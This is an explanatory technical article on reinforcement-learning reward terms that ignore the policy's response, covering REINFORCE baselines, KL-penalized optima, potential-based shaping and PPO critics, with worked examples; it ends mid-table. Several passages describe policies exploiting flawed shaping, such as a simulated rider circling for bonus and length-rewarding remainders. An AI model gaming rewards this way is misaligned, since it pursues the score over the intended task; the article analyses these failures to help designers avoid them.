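# Reward terms that ignore the policy's action and what they actually teach

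## What is a reward term that ignores the response, and why should it teach nothing?

Reinforcement learning is a family of training methods in which a program acts and receives a reward, a number from outside the program that rates the outcome. An update rule then changes the program's parameters so that highly rated actions become more probable. Developers of large language models use these methods late in training, once the model can already produce fluent text, to push it towards answers that people prefer or that a checker can confirm. Most real rewards are sums of several terms, such as points for a correct answer, a smaller bonus for following the format and a deduction for rambling. Sometimes one of these terms doesn't depend on the answer and has the same value whether the model solves the problem, fails it or replies with gibberish.

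A reward term that ignores the response has no effect, on average, on the direction training moves the model. The proof takes a few lines and goes back at least to 1992. The result is easy to over-read, because training uses sampled responses, and the term's contribution can be large on any given sample even though it averages to zero.

### One prompt, one response, one decision

A language model takes a prompt, x, and produces a response, y. For each prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible response, and this distribution, π(y|x), is the policy. Training changes the policy by changing the model's parameters, θ.

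Models write one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so one could treat each token as an action of its own. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, set out both views. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and since the reward arrives only when the response ends, the fine-grained and the coarse description share one objective. The coarse one is enough here. A prompt arrives from a fixed pool, the policy draws one response, a reward r(x, y) comes back, and the episode is over. Training tries to make the expected reward as large as possible:

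J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ],

where the average runs over prompts from the pool and over responses from the policy.

To climb J one needs its gradient, and nobody can sum over all possible responses to get it. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, walk through the standard way round the problem. For a fixed prompt, J is a sum of π(y|x)·r(x, y) over responses, and only π depends on θ. Since ∇π = π·∇log π, the gradient becomes

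∇J = E[ r(x, y) · ∇log π(y|x) ].

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so we can estimate it from a sample of them. Statisticians call the factor ∇log π(y|x) the score. It is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of response y fastest. To update the policy, we draw a response, compute its score, multiply the score by the reward, and move the parameters in the resulting direction.

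*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) named this recipe REINFORCE, an acronym whose O stands for "offset". The offset, now called the baseline, is a number b that one subtracts from the reward before multiplying. It must not depend on the response whose reward it adjusts. A common choice is the reward that the policy usually earns on that prompt. The result, r − b, is the advantage. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the subtraction changes the measure from how good the outcome was to how good it was compared with what one expected.

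Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. If training uses raw rewards instead, and they are all positive, each update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, including the bad ones. The policy then improves only because better responses get a stronger push.

### Where prompt-only terms come from

A reward term that ignores the response takes the same value for every response to a given prompt x, so we can write it as c(x). Its value can differ by any amount between prompts.

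A difficulty bonus is a deliberate example. A designer rates the problems in the training set and adds 2 to the reward whenever the prompt is a hard one, hoping the model will put more effort into it. This bonus is a c(x) because the model receives it whether or not it solves the problem. If the model received the bonus only for solving hard problems, the bonus would depend on the response and change the gradient. In code, the difference can be one missing multiplication by the correctness check.

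Reward models produce reward terms that depend only on the prompt by accident. A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, in which the predicted preference depends only on the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to both rewards changes no prediction, so the comparisons don't determine the overall reward level for each prompt. One prompt's responses may all score near 8 and another's near −3 for reasons unrelated to quality. The paper mentions that earlier work normalized rewards to an average of zero for each prompt to reduce the variance.

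In the last case, the reward is set before the model responds. Suppose a company runs a support chatbot, rates the user's mood from each incoming message, and includes that rating in the reward for the reply. An angry message lowers the reward by one point, whatever the model then writes. Shen and colleagues treat the general case, in which a reward that precedes an action adds zero to the expected gradient for that action, and dropping it changes only the variance. This doesn't apply to a mood rating taken after the reply, because the reply can affect it. In a long conversation, every rating after the first follows an earlier reply, even if it is taken before the next one.

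### The average score is zero

Add c(x) to the reward, and the gradient for that prompt gains one extra piece, the average of c(x)·∇log π(y|x). Because c(x) is the same for every response, it comes outside the average and leaves the average score behind. And the average score is

E[ ∇log π(y|x) ] = Σ_y π(y|x) · ∇π(y|x) / π(y|x) = Σ_y ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all responses sum to one at every setting of the parameters, so a change that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. This means that the scores, which are the gradients of each response's log probability, average to zero when weighted by how often the responses occur. Williams states this as a short lemma and uses it to prove that the average REINFORCE update follows the gradient of expected reward for any permissible baseline.

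There is a second route that needs almost no calculus. Adding c(x) to the reward adds E[c(x)] to J, and the average of c over a fixed pool of prompts does not involve θ. The whole landscape rises by a constant and the slopes stay where they were. (Theorists know a broader version of this under the name potential-based shaping, which covers additions to the reward at every step of an episode.)

A prompt-only reward term c(x) is a baseline b(x) with the opposite sign, so earlier results about baselines also apply to prompt-only terms. In *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) treat the baseline as a control variate, a quantity with a known average that is subtracted from a noisy estimate to reduce its variance. They observe that the baseline's contribution to the gradient averages to zero, so the designer can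 choose it solely to reduce variance.

The cancellation can fail when the subtracted number depends on the action. Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines*, point out that such a number cannot be moved outside the sum over actions, so the derivative of what remains need not be zero. This is the formal reason why a bonus for solving a hard problem behaves so differently from a bonus for being given one. Han and Hu state the requirement in terms of probability, allowing the baseline to be random and to depend on the prompt, or even on other responses to that prompt, provided that it is independent of the response being scored once the prompt is known.

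The responses must also come from the policy whose score we compute. If they come from an older or slightly different policy, we can weight each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies, which is called importance sampling. With exact ratios, the average score is zero again. Practical systems usually truncate or clip the ratios, and Han and Hu show that adding a constant to the reward then shifts the gradient.

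### The best policy under a KL penalty stays put

Much language-model training includes a leash: a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, measures the drift as the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's responses. For one prompt the objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL, where β sets how tight the leash is. Rafailov and colleagues give its optimum, a result they take from earlier work:

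π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ).

The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the response's reward, then divides by the normalizer Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalizing model output, derives this formula with a Lagrange multiplier and adds that the optimum is unique because the objective is strictly concave in the policy.

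Replacing r with r + c splits the exponential into exp(r/β)·exp(c/β). The second factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum Z(x), so it cancels and π_opt is unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues state as a lemma that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt lead to the same optimal policy.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) expresses the objective for any policy π as β·log Z(x) minus β times the KL from π to π_opt. The prompt-only term c(x) affects only Z(x), which does not depend on the policy, so adding a finite c(x) raises the best attainable value by exactly c(x) and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) absorbs response-independent terms into the normalizer in the same way, for a wider class of objectives whose reward part is a concave function of the policy.

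Suppose the reference policy gives a good response probability 0.7 and a bad one 0.3, the rewards are 1 and 0 respectively, and β = 1. The weights before normalizing are 0.7 × 2.718 = 1.90 and 0.3, so the optimal policy gives the good response probability 1.90/2.20, or about 0.86. Adding 5 to both rewards raises the normalizer Z(x) from 2.2 to about 327 but leaves that probability unchanged.

This describes where training would end up if optimization were perfect. The zero-average-score identity applies to the expected direction of each step. Neither result limits how far a single noisy step can stray, so it helps to follow one step to see what can happen.

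### One logit, two responses

This example keeps the two responses but drops the KL penalty. A single parameter, the logit θ, sets the probability p of the good response through the logistic function p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Williams calls this a Bernoulli-logistic unit and derives its score as y − p, where y is 1 for the good response and 0 for the bad one. At p = 0.7, the score is 0.3 for the good response and −0.7 for the bad one, so the average is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0, as it should be.

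The good response earns 1 and the bad one 0. We compare training on these rewards with training on the same rewards plus c = 5. Both use no baseline and one sampled response per estimate.

| | c = 0 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from a good response (70% of draws) | 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 | 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 |
| Estimate from a bad response (30% of draws) | 0 × (−0.7) = 0 | 5 × (−0.7) = −3.5 |
| Expected gradient | 0.21 | 0.21 |
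| Variance of the estimate | 0.019 | 5.9 |

The expected gradient is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in the first column and 0.7 × 1.8 − 0.3 × 3.5 = 0.21 in the second. The variance goes up by a factor of about 312, so one would have to average some 312 responses with the added constant to get an estimate as steady as a single response gives without it. (Had the 5 been a bonus for the good response only, the expected gradient would have been 6 × 0.21 = 1.26.)

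The direction of individual steps also changes. With c = 0, a good response raises the logit and a bad one leaves it unchanged, so no draw moves it the wrong way. With c = 5, three draws in ten lower it, each by almost twice as much as a good draw raises it. Williams describes this danger for a unit with two outputs, always-positive rewards and a baseline of zero, where learning becomes a biased random walk with some chance of settling on the worse output.

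Greensmith and colleagues supply the exact account of where the extra variance comes from. For a constant baseline, the variance above the attainable minimum equals the average squared score times the squared distance between the baseline in use and the best one. With two actions, the best baseline weights each action's reward by the *other* action's probability, which here gives 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. Subtract 0.3 and both draws yield an estimate of exactly 0.21, with no variance left. The average squared score is also 0.21 in this example, so

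variance = 0.21 × (b − 0.3 − c)².

With b = 0 and c = 0, the baseline is off by 0.3, and the formula gives 0.21 × 0.3² ≈ 0.019. Adding the constant moves the best baseline to 5.3 while b stays at 0, so the result rises to 0.21 × 5.3² ≈ 5.9. All of the damage comes from the missing baseline, so a suitable baseline removes it.

The obvious baseline to try is the average reward, which is 0.7 without the constant and 5.7 with it. In both cases it is 0.4 away from the baseline that minimizes variance, and it gives a variance of 0.034. This removes nearly all the noise that c added, but when c = 0 it is a little worse than using no baseline. Greensmith and colleagues warn that the average reward, though popular as a baseline, can be suboptimal. Twelve years earlier, Williams had written that his analysis gave no basis for preferring one baseline to another.

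The quadratic growth also occurs beyond the one-parameter toy example. *CORD* (Zhou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trains a small policy to choose the order in which a diffusion language model reveals its tokens. Such a model fills in masked positions instead of writing from left to right. The policy makes one random decision per prompt, drawing 24 coefficients, and then receives a single reward. In the paper's calculation for a constant reward c, the gradient estimate with respect to the policy's mean coefficients has an expected value of zero and an expected squared length of c²n/(Kσ²), where n is the number of coefficients, K the number of samples per prompt and σ the spread of the draws. Doubling c therefore quadruples the noise, while doubling K only halves it. To remove this noise, *CORD* uses a leave-one-out baseline, which subtracts from each sample's reward the average reward of the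 other samples for that prompt. When all the rewards for a prompt are equal, every advantage is zero and the noise disappears exactly.

"No expected effect" is therefore a weaker claim than "no effect". The first holds for any finite c(x) under the conditions above. Whether the second holds, even approximately, depends on what the training method subtracts from the reward and how else it changes the result before updating the policy.

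### A batch of two prompts

An example with a single prompt leaves out part of the problem, since in real training c(x) differs between prompts and the update rule often pools them. Training methods differ in which rewards they average together and in what they divide by. A batch of two prompts with four sampled responses each is enough to show these differences, with a task reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one.

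| Prompt | Task rewards of the four responses | Prompt-only bonus c(x) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 2 |

Prompt B is harder, and a designer has attached a difficulty bonus of 2 to it. All four of B's responses, including the three failures, receive the bonus on top of their task reward. The bonus is the same for every response to a given prompt, but it varies across the eight responses in the batch.

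## What does potential-based shaping theory say about such terms?

So far, a whole response has counted as one action. Most reinforcement learning theory uses smaller steps, and when each token is an action, "ignores the action" becomes ambiguous. Suppose a trainer adds a bonus at every step based on how promising the text looks so far. The bonus is the same whatever token the policy picks next, but it still depends on the policy, because the policy's earlier tokens produced the text.

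Potential-based shaping theory identifies step-by-step rewards that add up to a term that depends only on the prompt once the response is complete. The theory applies to Markov decision processes, in which a policy in state s takes an action a, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). For a language model, the state is the prompt and the tokens written so far, and each action appends one token. The episode ends when the model writes an end-of-text token or reaches its length limit. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the return, which is the sum of all rewards with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Language-model training often sets it to 1 so that late rewards count as much as early ones.

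### The theorem of 1999

Potential-based shaping theory grew out of a problem with a simulated bicycle. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), quotes the 1998 report by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated rider for driving towards a goal but didn't punish it for driving away. The rider circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen simplifies the problem to a few states in which every move has a reward of −1 and every move in the right direction earns a bonus of 3. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the rider gains 1 per round trip and can repeat the trip forever. Subtracting a further 3 for each step back removes this gain, because a round trip then totals −2, as it did without the bonus.

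Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this cure into a theorem. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward of each step

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

For any Φ, a policy is optimal with the added reward if and only if it is optimal without it, so the potential-based form is sufficient to preserve the optimal policies. The form is also necessary to guarantee this in every task, because for any other reward that depends on the transition, one can construct a task in which a policy that is optimal with the added reward is suboptimal without it.

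The second half means that no other form is safe for all transition dynamics, as Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Readers often take it to mean that only potential-based terms are ever safe, but the abstract adds the qualifier "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process). A designer who knows how the environment moves from state to state can therefore consider other terms. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterizes all the reward transformations that preserve a given task's optimal policies.

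The sufficiency half has a short proof. Follow one episode from its first state s₀ to its last state s_N and add up the discounted shaping rewards:

Σ_{t=0}^{N−1} γ^t [ γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ] = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

In the discounted sum of shaping rewards, the potential of each intermediate state appears twice with the same power of γ, added when the policy enters the state and subtracted when it leaves. These terms cancel, leaving only the terms for the first and last states. If the last state has potential zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀).

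For a language model, s₀ is the prompt x. If we treat each response as a single action, shaping adds c(x) = −Φ(x), which depends only on the prompt, to the reward of every response. The results about baselines and about the optimum under a KL penalty therefore apply directly.

The translation also runs the other way. Take any prompt-only term c(x), assign the potential −c(x) to the prompt and to every unfinished response, and assign zero to every finished one. With γ = 1 the shaping reward is zero at each step until the last, which pays c(x). A difficulty bonus that arrives together with the correctness reward is therefore already a shaping term. (With γ below 1 the same bonus would shrink as the response grew longer, and the policy could influence it.)

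Klassen's slides prove the theorem through the recursive equation for optimal values. Let V(s) be the return a policy can expect from state s onward, and Q(s, a) the return it can expect after taking action a there. The slides also remark that shaping lowers both by Φ(s) for every policy, including bad ones, which matters more for policy gradients than the theorem itself. The full ranking of policies stays the same, and so does Q − V, the exact advantage of a token. A trainer with the true values would therefore make the same update with or without shaping. Real trainers estimate these values, and a critic that has not yet learned the shifted ones causes a separate problem.

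### A three-token response

Suppose the potential is 0.4 for the prompt, 0.6 after one token, 0.3 after two tokens, and 0 for the finished response. The potential might be a model's estimate of the chance of a correct answer, in which case the drop from 0.6 to 0.3 suggests that the second token was a mistake.

| Token | Potential before → after | Added reward, γ = 1 | Added reward, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
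| First | 0.4 → 0.6 | +0.2 | +0.14 |
| Second | 0.6 → 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.33 |
| Third | 0.3 → 0 | −0.3 | −0.30 |
| Plain sum | | −0.4 | −0.49 |

With γ = 1, the sum is −0.4, the negative of the prompt's potential, and it would be the same for any other response to this prompt. Adding the potential itself as each state is reached, instead of the difference in potentials, would give this response an extra 0.9 and another response a different amount.

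The last column shows a mistake that is easy to make in code. The shaping term uses γ = 0.9, but the trainer adds up the rewards without discounting them. Had it discounted them too, the total would have been 0.14 − 0.9 × 0.33 − 0.81 × 0.30 = −0.4 again. Without discounting, the potentials in the middle no longer cancel, and the sum becomes

−Φ(s₀) − (1 − γ)·[Φ(s₁) + Φ(s₂)] = −0.4 − 0.1 × 0.9 = −0.49.

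This total now depends on the tokens. A response that passed through two texts with potential 0.1 would total −0.42, so the policy gains 0.07 by producing worse-looking text along the way. The leftover also grows with length. At γ = 0.99 and an average potential of 0.5, a response of 1,000 tokens loses about 5 points, while a correct answer may be worth 1.

### The potential at the end of the text

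The proof needs the last potential to be zero, or at least the same for every response. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample for when it isn't, in which a state offers two actions that both end the episode. One leads to a goal with reward 0 and potential 1000, the other to a goal with reward 100 and potential 10. With shaping, the first action is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ (omitting the starting state's potential, which is subtracted from both), so the policy prefers the zero-reward goal whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

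An earlier proposal was to give no shaping reward on the final step. Grześ rejects it because the states just before the goals can differ in potential in the same way. He instead sets the potential to zero in whichever state ends the episode. That state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) stress in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the rule also covers episodes cut off by a time limit. A language model's response therefore needs a final potential of zero even if the token limit cuts it off mid-sentence.

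In text generation, the guarantee depends entirely on this end condition. A text contains its own history, so exactly one sequence of tokens leads to it from the prompt. For any per-token reward f, we can therefore define Φ of a text as the sum of the f-rewards collected so far. With γ = 1, the difference in potential at each step is then f itself, so every per-token reward has the potential-based form, including rewards for flattery or for writing the letter e. The effect of such a reward on training depends on the final potential, which equals the total of f over the response. If that total varies between responses, the term is an ordinary reward and changes what the policy learns.

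The theorem does not guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same when the potential is a reward model's score of the text so far and that score is still used once the text is complete. People are often tempted to choose this potential. The shaping rewards then add up to the score of the finished response minus the score of the prompt, which may still be a sensible reward.

### What shaping can still change

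One reason to use shaping, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged, is that it can act as a baseline. Many policy-gradient methods weight each token's score only by the rewards that come after it, since a token can't affect earlier rewards. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards from step t onward add up to −Φ(s_t), so shaping subtracts a separate baseline from each token's weight. In the three-token example, if the finished response earns a task reward of 1, the tokens get weights of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7 instead of 1, 1 and 1. If it fails, they get −0.4, −0.6 and −0.3.

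The expected gradient is the same in either case, but whether the estimate becomes less noisy depends on the potential. Klassen's slides recommend a potential close to the best attainable value V*, which would make the optimal value of every state zero. A poor potential adds noise, for the same reason the constant of 5 was so harmful in the two-response example. A trainer that gives all tokens of a response the same weight, computed from the total reward, gets none of this per-token credit, because the shaping only adds −0.4 to the total for every response to the prompt.

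In value-based methods, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the initial value estimates. Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a) and after every step moves an entry towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. The first receives shaping rewards, while the second receives none but starts with every entry Q(s, a) higher by Φ(s). If both learn from the same experiences, every update to one table equals the corresponding update to the other. The proof is by induction. The terms γΦ(s′) and −Φ(s), which the first learner gets through its reward, enter the second learner's updates through its own estimates.

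The two learners' Q-tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Any rule that chooses actions only by the differences between their Q-values therefore gives both learners the same action probabilities. Wiewiora lists greedy, epsilon-greedy and softmax selection as examples. A fixed potential thus serves as an initial estimate of the Q-values, which learning gradually replaces.

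Starting Q-values can greatly affect how fast a learner learns. Wiewiora cites earlier work in which a learner with pessimistic starting values may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find a goal, while optimistic values reduce this to polynomial time in deterministic environments. Müller and Kudenko tested a learner on a 25 by 25 grid, using V*, supposedly the best guidance available, as the potential and varying only the starting Q-values. With −1 or 1, the learner didn't converge within 100,000 steps. With 0, it converged quickly but took much longer to settle, and a starting value of 0.01 fixed that. They also show that adding a constant to the potential of all non-terminal states can speed up learning, although the shift is irrelevant under the theorem.

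How much of this applies to language models is uncertain. Bahrpeyma warns against extending Wiewiora's equivalence to nonlinear function approximation, which includes neural networks. He also finds the theory of when shaping helps much less developed than the theory of when it does no harm.

### Potentials that change during training

The theorem of 1999 assumes a fixed potential. In practice the potential is often a model that keeps learning. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko proved that the guarantee survives if the bookkeeping is right, and Bahrpeyma sets out what this involves. With Φ_k for the potential in force at step k, the shaping reward must be

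F_k = γΦ_{k+1}(s′) − Φ_k(s).

The shaping term must use the same potential value for a state when the policy enters it and when the policy leaves it. The middle terms then cancel as before, and the sum is −Φ₀(s₀), provided the terminal potential is still zero.

Suppose someone retrains the potential model after the first token in the three-token example, and the text after that token now scores 0.8 instead of 0.6. If the trainer added 0.6 on reaching that text and subtracts 0.8 on leaving it, the total is 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.3 = −0.6. This is 0.2 lower than it would have been without the retraining, and the difference is a penalty for having written that particular token. In language-model training, such updates would usually happen between batches, so one version of Φ scores each whole response. Within a batch, every response to a prompt then still gets the same total, though the total differs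 from one batch to the next.

Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of refreshing old shaping rewards in stored data. Recomputing only the arrival value with the newest potential breaks the cancellation, but recomputing the departure value as well gives a valid fixed-potential term at that moment. The learner then faces a series of slightly different shaped tasks, all with the same optimal policies, and there is no general theorem about how well it handles these changes.

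### Potentials that depend on the action

Advice is usually about actions ("turn right here"), so a function of the state alone expresses it poorly. In a 2003 paper, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan therefore let the potential depend on the action too. The shaping terms then sum to −Φ(s, a), where a is the first action, so the total depends on which action the learner takes first. To recover the original optimum, the learner has to add Φ(s, a) back when it chooses an action.

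*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method that accepts any reward an expert writes and learns a potential from it alongside the main task, starting from zero. Once the potential has settled, the shaping reward matches the expert's reward on average. They argued that the correction above is then unnecessary, because the term left over is the initial potential, which is zero for all actions. On a 20-by-20 grid, adding the expert's reward directly trapped the learner in loops, while the new method sped up learning.

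*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020, with Harutyunyan among the co-authors) shows that this argument is flawed, because a zero starting potential does not guarantee that the best policy stays the best. The learner chooses actions throughout training, and summing the shaping rewards from time t leaves behind the potential at time t. By then that potential differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best. The method's own result also shows the problem. If the shaping reward averages out to the expert's reward for every action, the learner faces the same expected rewards as if the expert's reward had been added directly, which can change the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction, found that the corrected method no longer benefited from good advice, and proposed biasing the policy towards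 the advice early on and fading the bias to zero.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what is necessary for a reward term to preserve optimal policies. These policies stay optimal as long as the best actions stay tied for best and all others stay worse, and a term can meet this condition even if its total depends on the actions. The paper's method uses the learner's value estimates to reduce an exploration bonus only where the bonus would reverse a preference between actions. In tests on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, this method beat a plain exploration bonus, while the potential-based methods and the fading method did not. This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem, since value estimates are information about the particular task.

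When training includes a KL penalty, a reward term can preserve the ranking of actions and still change the optimal policy. In the earlier KL example, suppose the bad response's reward rises from 0 to 0.5. The good response is still better, so without the penalty the optimal policy doesn't change. With the penalty, the optimal probability of the good response drops from 0.86 to about 0.79, because it depends on the gap between the rewards. A potential-based term whose potential is zero at the end of the episode doesn't change that gap.

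### Shaping in work with language models

Some recent work uses a language model to supply the potential and trains a different agent. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) show a small vision-language model pairs of images from simulated robot tasks, ask which image is closer to the goal, and fit a potential to the answers. They set the potential to zero in terminal states and cap it at 0.9, below the goal reward of 1. When the potential changes, they recompute the stored shaping rewards. This is close to what the theory requires, with the reservation about moving targets. It also makes good use of the guarantee, since wrong answers from the small model should only slow learning.

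In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model split a task into subgoals and score progress towards the current one. They offer a proof of invariance and a numerical check on a three-state task, where the optimal policy stayed the same under four different potentials. The check is less reassuring than it looks because the terminal state kept its potential, which can change the optimal policy. For a constant potential of 1, they report that the best value moves from 0.9 to 0.71, which is 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, and the 0.81 comes from the terminal state. A terminal potential of −3 in the same task would make it better to loop forever than to finish. Scores between 0 and 1 can't cause that failure, but they can cause the one Grześ described when a task can end in several ways.

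Their algorithm also gives the agent extra reward when the subgoal changes, because it scores both the old and the new state against the subgoal that was active before the step. When the agent completes a subgoal, it receives the high score of the state it reaches, but the next step subtracts only that state's low score under the new subgoal. The agent keeps the difference, so the term works partly as a bonus for completing subgoals. Scoring the reached state against the new subgoal would remove this bonus.

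The language model is itself the policy in *Length Value Model* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a network to predict at each token how much text is still to come. The prediction is a number between −1 and 0, with values near 0 meaning that the end is close. An appendix proposes using this number as a potential, set to zero at the end-of-text token. A token that brings the end nearer than expected would earn a positive shaping reward, but the discounted total would be the same for every response to a given prompt, whatever its length. At γ = 0.99 and a shaping strength of 1, a prompt with about 100 tokens predicted to follow has a potential of −0.63, so the discounted total for any response would be +0.63.

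Zhang and colleagues state the conditions correctly. The discount must match the one in the return, and the network must stay frozen while the policy trains, because it predicts the behaviour of one particular policy. They distinguish this use from adding predicted length to the objective, which does change the optimal policy. They did not test the proposal with reinforcement learning. All the potentials are negative, so if the shaping term uses a discount below one but the trainer sums rewards without discounting, the shaping terms leave a positive remainder that grows with every token. A term meant to mark progress towards the end would then reward the model for writing more.

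In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and claims policy invariance for the result. A small network scores the whole response, and Chu writes the score as a sum of potential differences over the tokens, but nothing sets the final potential to zero. Chu argues in a proof sketch that the sum doesn't depend on the policy because it depends only on the initial and terminal states, but the terminal state is the response the policy wrote. An additional loss keeps the score close to the potential-based form, but any function of the response has that form, so the loss restricts nothing in principle.

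The network's training also suggests that its terms don't meet the theorem's conditions. Its main loss trains it to separate preferred responses from rejected ones, and a term that met the conditions would add the same total to both. Chu reports a win rate of 90.8% on a chat benchmark against 84.3% for plain GRPO, and 53.4% against 44.5% on mathematics problems. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a prompt's responses, so a total shared by all of them would have cancelled out before the update. If the shaping network produced these gains, it did so by changing the reward.

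## What does the term do under PPO?

GRPO cancels a prompt-only term by subtracting an average that contains it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead subtracts a prediction made by a second network, the critic, which can cancel the term only after learning it from past rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, count PPO among the most widely adopted methods for training on human preferences, so it matters how well critics learn such terms and what happens when they don't.

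### From reward to update

PPO treats each token as an action. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and every token then gets a reward. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual setup, in which the last token gets the score for the whole response and every token gets a small KL penalty, β·log(π/π_ref), for drifting from the reference policy. A prompt-only term c(x) is added to the score, so it also goes to the last token.

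The critic takes in the prompt and the text so far and predicts the sum of the rewards still to come. If V(s_t) is its prediction just before token t, the change that token t brings is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t),

with V equal to zero once the response has ended. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine these changes into an advantage for each token:

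A_t = δ_t + (γλ)δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

The method, called GAE, has a parameter λ between 0 and 1 that sets how much the advantage relies on the critic. At λ = 0, the critic's prediction for the next state replaces all rewards after the current one. At λ = 1, the later predictions cancel, and the advantage is the discounted sum of the remaining rewards minus V(s_t).

Schulman and colleagues also read the formula as reward shaping. Each δ_t is the ordinary reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the critic's prediction, and GAE sums these shaped rewards with the steeper discount γλ. In the three-token example, a mismatch between the two discounts left a remainder that depended on the tokens. Schulman and colleagues accept such a remainder in GAE because the steeper discount reduces noise.

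Many implementations then whiten the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The trainer uses the advantages to update the policy, clipping large changes in token probabilities, and fits the critic to the observed returns.

Suppose γ = 1 and the critic has fully learned c(x), so all its predictions for this prompt are higher by c(x). Before the last token, c(x) cancels in each δ_t because the next prediction and the current one both include it, with opposite signs. At the last token, the c(x) in the reward cancels the c(x) in the current prediction. Every advantage is therefore the same as without the term, for any λ.

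### A critic that has learned 60% of the bonus

Suppose a policy answers a prompt correctly half the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. A good critic predicts 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If both responses also get a bonus of c = 2 and the critic has learned 60% of it, or 1.2, the critic predicts 1.7, while the rewards are 3 and 2. The advantages become +1.3 and +0.3, so the update reinforces the wrong response as well as the correct one.

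On average this does no harm. The missing 0.8 is the same for both responses, so it multiplies the average score, which is zero. In the one-logit model from earlier, the correct response contributes 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 and the wrong one 0.3 × (−0.5) = −0.15. Their average is 0.25, exactly what the perfect critic gives. But the perfect critic gives 0.25 on every draw, whereas these draws have a standard deviation of 0.4, larger than the signal itself. (A critic that overshot by 0.8 would make both advantages negative and add the same amount of noise.)

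Whitening spreads the damage to other prompts. In the two-prompt batch, B has a bonus of 2 and A has none. The table lists one advantage per response, on the assumption that the critic knows each prompt's success rate and that all responses are equally long.

| Responses | Whitened advantage, bonus fully learned | Whitened advantage, 60% learned |
|---|---|---|
| A, correct (three) | +0.58 | −0.25 |
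| A, wrong (one) | −1.73 | −1.95 |
| B, wrong (three) | −0.58 | +0.25 |
| B, correct (one) | +1.73 | +1.95 |

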